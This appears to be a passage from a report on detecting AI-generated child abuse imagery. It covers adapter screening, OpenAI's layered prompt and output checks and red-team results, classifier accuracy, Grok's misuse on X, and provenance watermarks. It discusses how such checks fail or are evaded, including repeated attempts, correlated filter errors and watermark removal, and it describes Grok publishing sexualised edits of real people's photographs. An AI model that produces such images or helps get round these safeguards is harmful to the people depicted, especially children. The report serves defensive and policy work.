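Africa and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, found a way to screen an adapter without running a model at all. An adapter changes each layer it modifies by adding a matrix, ΔW, to the layer's weights. In a simplified case, the effect on an input x is

ΔW x = γ(aᵀx)w

Here a is the cue the adapter responds to, and aᵀx measures how strongly that cue is present in the input. The adapter pushes the layer's output in the direction w, with strength γ (gamma). A real adapter pushes in several directions, but a standard calculation called singular value decomposition ranks them by strength. Africa and colleagues keep only the strongest direction from each layer, join these and give the result to a simple classifier. An ordinary computer can do this without a graphics processor.

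They trained 300 adapters on synthetic faces of children, youths and adults as a proxy for harmful adapters, which they did not use, and tested whether the classifier could tell which age group each adapter was trained on. It reached an AUROC of 0.993, averaged over each group against the other two. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen member of a category than to a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Gaussian probing scored 0.967 on the same task.

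A method with an AUROC of 0.993 can have an accuracy well below 99.3%. In a broader test with seven kinds of subject, from birds to textures, the new method had an AUROC of about 0.98 but an average accuracy of only 76% across the categories. To use the method, a site has to choose a score threshold, and the error rates depend on that choice.

Africa and colleagues also tested the age classifier on 627 adapters that had nothing to do with age. It was unsure about all of them, as it should be. Its confidence in its top choice never exceeded 70% and averaged 37%, close to the 33% expected from guessing among three age groups. This is encouraging for a site where most uploads are unrelated to children, but these were easy cases. An adapter trained on harmless pictures of children should get a high score, because the classifier detects whether an adapter depicts children, not whether it depicts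 abuse. A site would also need to detect sexual content in the adapter, and Africa and colleagues did not test that combination.

The researchers acknowledge that success on harmless proxies does not guarantee success on CSAM. Each base model also needs its own classifier, and the test adapters each contained a single concept, while real ones can be messier. The method withstood several simple attempts to disguise an adapter, but two others were moderately effective, and the researchers withheld the details. Combining the method with Gaussian probing worked better on the seven-subject test than either did alone, so a site with enough computing power could use both.

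Offenders share many harmful adapters privately, so these never reach a public site. The weight-based check could still help investigators who seize such files, because it works without a description of the adapter or a sample of its output.

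## How well do checks on prompts and outputs work, and what do provenance marks add?

A company that runs its own model can check every request before and after generation. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) outlines how the company does this for its image generator and gives some test results. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes the checks it applies across its products.

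### One request, step by step

Suppose a user uploads a photograph and types an instruction to change it.

1. A language model compares the request with OpenAI's policies. If it finds a violation, it refuses, and the request never reaches the image generator.
2. Software checks the photograph against hashes of known CSAM, and a classifier scores it for abuse that nobody has catalogued yet.
3. A second model, the "safety reasoning model", examines the text and the photograph together. An instruction that is harmless for one picture can be abusive for another.
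4. The generator produces an image, unless it refuses. OpenAI trains its models not to generate harmful material, so this is a further barrier.
5. The safety reasoning model examines the finished image before the user sees it, and blocks it if it violates policy.
6. If a classifier has flagged possible abuse, trained staff can review the case.
7. OpenAI bans the account and reports the upload or request to NCMEC. Where abuse seems to be continuing, staff investigate further and send a supplemental report.

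Banned users sometimes open new accounts, and OpenAI has investigators who look for them. OpenAI has a harder time acting against people who reach the model through another company's app, because it may see only that company's account. It therefore asks developers to send a stable, anonymised identifier for each user. OpenAI tells the developer if one of those users tries to make CSAM, and bans developers who let a pattern of abuse continue.

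In November 2026 OpenAI added a milder response for people who use ChatGPT to look for abuse material. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that ChatGPT now interrupts them with a warning, points them to specialist help, removes the conversation and pauses their access for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to account closure or a report to the authorities.

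### What the tests of ChatGPT Images found

OpenAI tested the whole system with prompts designed to produce forbidden images. The table compares the new generator's two versions, Sunburst and Flare, with their predecessor, ChatGPT Images 2.0.

| Prompts | Model | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All categories | Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| All categories | Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |
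| All categories | Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |
| Sexual content | Sunburst | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Sexual content | Flare | 14.5% | 84.5% | 1.04% |
| Sexual content | Images 2.0 | 10.4% | 87.6% | 2.07% |

OpenAI mentions "multiple evaluation stacks for higher-risk categories around minors" but publishes no figures from them, so the sexual-content rows are the closest available proxy for child safety.

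The good results in those rows probably come from a small test. The percentages are consistent with a set of 193 sexual prompts, of which one produced an unsafe image with Sunburst, two with Flare and four with Images 2.0. One failure in 193 is compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 3%. OpenAI acknowledges that none of the differences in unsafe images shown is statistically significant, and that the automated labels may contain errors.

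If the true rate were 0.52%, a user would need about 575 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one unsafe image, by the calculation Creţu and colleagues used for data filtering. Needing that many attempts is a serious obstacle only if OpenAI acts on the failed ones.

Adding a second check helps less when it misses the same abusive requests as the first. If two checks each miss 10% of these requests, 1% get past both when their errors are unrelated, but 10% do when the errors are identical. OpenAI uses the same safety reasoning model to check inputs and outputs, so the two checks probably miss some of the same requests, although the language model in the first step provides a separate check.

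### Why people still review the flags

The rarer abusive images are, the lower a classifier's precision. If p is the share of images that are abusive, R the recall and F the false-positive rate, then

precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F)

On a hypothetical service, one image in 10,000 is abusive, and a classifier has 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Among a million images, the classifier would find 90 of the 100 abusive ones and wrongly flag about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Its precision would be about 8%, meaning that about 11 of every 12 flags would be wrong.

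The service can block all 1,090 images automatically, since a wrongly blocked user loses only a picture. It can't reasonably ban or report 1,000 innocent people, so a person has to review the flags first. For even half of the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%.

Checking prompts first can improve the classifier's precision. Suppose the service runs the same classifier only on images from requests that a prompt check has marked as suspicious, and one in 100 of those images is abusive. If the classifier's error rates stay the same, its precision rises to about 90%. However, it misses all abusive images from requests that the prompt check didn't mark.

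The same arithmetic makes advertised precision figures hard to interpret. This classifier would have a precision of 99.9% on a test set in which half the images are abusive.

### Thorn's Safer

Many companies buy detection tools from Thorn, whose product, Safer, combines three of them. The first uses several hashing methods to match files against hashes of verified CSAM. The second is a classifier that estimates whether a new image or video is abusive, and the third is a classifier that looks for signs of child sexual exploitation in text. Thorn's *Protect your AI model from misuse* recommends the image and video classifier for training data, user uploads and outputs.

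Thorn trained the image and video classifier partly on data from NCMEC's CyberTipline, the channel through which companies report suspected abuse. Hive, a content-moderation software company, also provides the classifier to its customers. According to Hive's *CSAM Detection*, the software converts a file into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and permanently deletes the original. The classifier then gives the embedding a score between 0 and 1. Each customer must decide how high a score should trigger a block or a review.

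Thorn's *Proactive Solution for CSE and CSAM Detection* lists Vimeo, Patreon, Stability AI, Slack and Bluesky as customers, and OpenAI also uses Thorn's classifier on uploads. In 2025, 86 companies used Thorn's detection products to process 415.3 billion files and found 5.3 million suspected CSAM files, according to Thorn's *2025 Impact*. Thorn's *Safer Impact Report 2026* attributes more than 3.84 million of these to the classifier. The text classifier processed about 318.5 million lines and flagged 1.3 million, or roughly one in 245.

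These figures count flags, so they are weak evidence of accuracy. Thorn's *2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that customers processed about 1.1 trillion files in the first half of 2026, far more than in all of 2025, but found only 1.4 million files of suspected abuse material. The rate fell from about 13 per million files to about 1.3. The totals don't show whether it fell because customers scanned different files or changed their thresholds, because abuse declined, or because detection got worse.

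Almost no public accuracy figures exist for Safer. *New AI tool detects child sexual abuse material with '99% precision'*, an undated article reposted on gogolos.pages.dev, gives one in its headline, but that figure is of little use without the recall, the threshold or the make-up of the test set. A classifier can reach 99% precision by flagging only the most obvious cases.

*Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) counts fewer than five commercial classifiers for new CSAM, with Safer and Google's Content Safety API dominating the market. Some vendors train their classifiers on confirmed abuse images. Others combine a nudity detector with an age estimator, which avoids the need for illegal training data but detects a narrower range of abuse. A safety engineer choosing between products often can't find out which method a vendor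 uses or how often the product fails.

### OpenAI's classifier and its model card

OpenAI (2026) published the first detailed public figures on 16 November 2026 in a model card for a new CSAM image classifier, a document describing how the model was built, what it is for and how well it performs. OpenAI trained and evaluated the classifier with help from NCMEC, which allowed it to use access-controlled data from past cases. The classifier gives one signal for CSAM and another for whether the material may be AI-generated.

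OpenAI estimated that on images uploaded by users, the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. If the old tool flagged 100 images and 10 were abusive, the new one would flag 52 and still find about 10, which raises precision from 10% to 19%. This matches Newsroom America's report that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse. The higher precision would save reviewers from checking many images unnecessarily, but it doesn't mean the new tool catches more abuse.

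Three companies also tested the classifier. At fal, which hosts generative models, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM. At invideo AI, a video-making service, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. SafetyKit, a moderation company, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. These results are not comparable because they measure different things. The fal figure is precision for high-confidence flags, SafetyKit's is recall for one kind of image, and invideo AI's ban rate depends on the company's rules as well as on whether the flags were right.

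The most troubling result is a racial gap in detection. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the main signal detected about 61.3% of the CSAM images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups in the test. The classifier therefore missed 38.7% of the images of Black children, two and a half to four times the rate for other groups. The cause is unknown. The labels use US racial categories, which are a poor guide to what a person looks like, and the test set may not represent real abuse imagery. Even so, the gap is too large for a company to ignore when it sets a threshold or decides what people should review.

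ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) reports that the classifier also performs worse on images of the youngest children, and that OpenAI has not tested it on video. ROOST, a non-profit that builds open-source safety tools, has connected the classifier to Coop, its free software for reviewing and reporting flagged content. The classifier is also free, but an organisation must apply to OpenAI and show that it can review flagged material and report it to NCMEC. This condition makes sense because many flags are likely to be wrong.

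### Does publishing the weaknesses help offenders?

Companies have been reluctant to publish this information, partly because it invites criticism or legal liability. A more serious worry is that offenders could use it to avoid detection. François and colleagues answer that people trying to evade a detector will look for its weaknesses anyway, and that cybersecurity experts broadly agree that secrecy alone is a bad defence. A company that knows where its classifier is weak can lower the threshold for those images, send more of them to reviewers or add another tool. Researchers also learn where to direct their efforts.

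The argument is persuasive for overall error rates. A safety team can see from a recall of 61.3% that it needs to do something about those images, and the figure is of little practical use to an offender. The argument is weaker for detailed accounts of how to fool a detector, and Africa and colleagues were right to withhold such details about their check on adapters.

François is the founding president of ROOST, which has an interest in the success of classifiers that work with its software. But the case for disclosure doesn't depend on OpenAI's product being good. With only one model card in the field, nobody can tell whether a recall of 61.3% for Black children is unusually bad or typical.

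François and colleagues propose a way to compare classifiers without giving companies illegal images. A trusted body such as NCMEC or the IWF would hold a secure test set, developers would submit their classifiers, and the body would return error rates broken down by type of content and demographic group. ROOST has also begun independent research, led by Rebecca Portnoff, into the accuracy of existing tools. Portnoff co-wrote the Safety by Design progress report.

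### When the checks are missing: Grok

Users of the social network X could reply publicly to someone else's photograph and ask Grok, the AI model of Elon Musk's company xAI, to edit it. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, people used it on a large scale to make sexualised versions of photographs of women and, in some cases, children, and Grok posted the results publicly.

The service did not reliably block requests to sexualise photographs of real people or stop the resulting images before publishing them. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January 2026, and the European Commission opened its own later that month.

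X first restricted Grok's image tools on its network to paying subscribers. This made users easier to trace but left the capability in place. In mid-January the company said it had blocked edits showing real people in revealing clothing for all users, including subscribers. When Reuters reporters tested Grok afterwards with photographs of themselves and one another, it still produced sexualised images in many cases. Those tests involved only adults, so they don't show how well the new restrictions protected children.

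The episode is evidence about a badly protected service rather than about the limits of checks on prompts and outputs, because xAI controlled the model throughout and could change its behaviour within days once it chose to.

### Why the checks don't bind open-weight models

Every step in the ChatGPT example runs on OpenAI's computers, so none of them applies when someone runs an open-weight model at home. In its checklist, Thorn advises companies with cloud-based systems to scan prompts, uploads and outputs, while its advice on open-source models is about choosing responsible hosting platforms.

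A company that hosts the same model can protect it much better by adding its own checks. Classifiers can also catch images made on a private computer if the offender later uploads them to a service that scans for abuse. By then the images already exist, so detection serves to find the people involved rather than to prevent the images from being made.

### What provenance marks add

Investigators who find an abuse image need to know whether it shows a real child who may be in danger now. Weeks spent looking for a child who doesn't exist leave them less time to find real children. gen-ai.news' *OpenAI wants to stop deepfakes from overwhelming child abuse tiplines* (2026) gives this as a reason why OpenAI's classifier signals whether an image is AI-generated. A classifier can only estimate an image's origin from its appearance, whereas a provenance mark records the origin when the generator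 makes the image.

ChatGPT Images 2.5 uses two kinds of mark. The first is signed metadata in a format called C2PA, after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. The generator's software writes a short record of which system made the image, computes a hash of the image, and signs both with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check who signed the record and whether the image has changed since. The record is stored in the file alongside the image, so it is lost if a website strips the metadata or someone takes a screenshot.

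The second is SynthID, a watermark from Google DeepMind. Software makes tiny changes across the picture that people can't see but a detector can recognise. Because the signal is in the pixels, it can remain after the metadata is lost. It usually carries less information than a signed record, and a detector can identify it only with some degree of statistical confidence. OpenAI therefore uses the two together, and acknowledges that there is "no single solution to provenance".

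Neither kind of mark is dependable against someone determined to remove it. Researchers at the University of Waterloo reported in 2025 that they could remove watermarks from several leading systems more than half the time. Ordinary uploading can also keep the information from reaching viewers. When The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with C2PA metadata to eight social platforms in October 2025, only one told viewers that it wasn't real.

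A valid provenance mark is much more informative than a missing one. Investigators can use it to identify the system that made an image, then ask the provider for the account's records. An unmarked image might be a photograph, the output of an open-weight model that never added a mark, or an image that has lost its mark.

A child may need help even when an image carries a valid provenance mark. The generator may have altered a photograph of a real child, who could be suffering ongoing abuse or have been targeted by someone they know. Investigators still have to ask where the original photograph came from.
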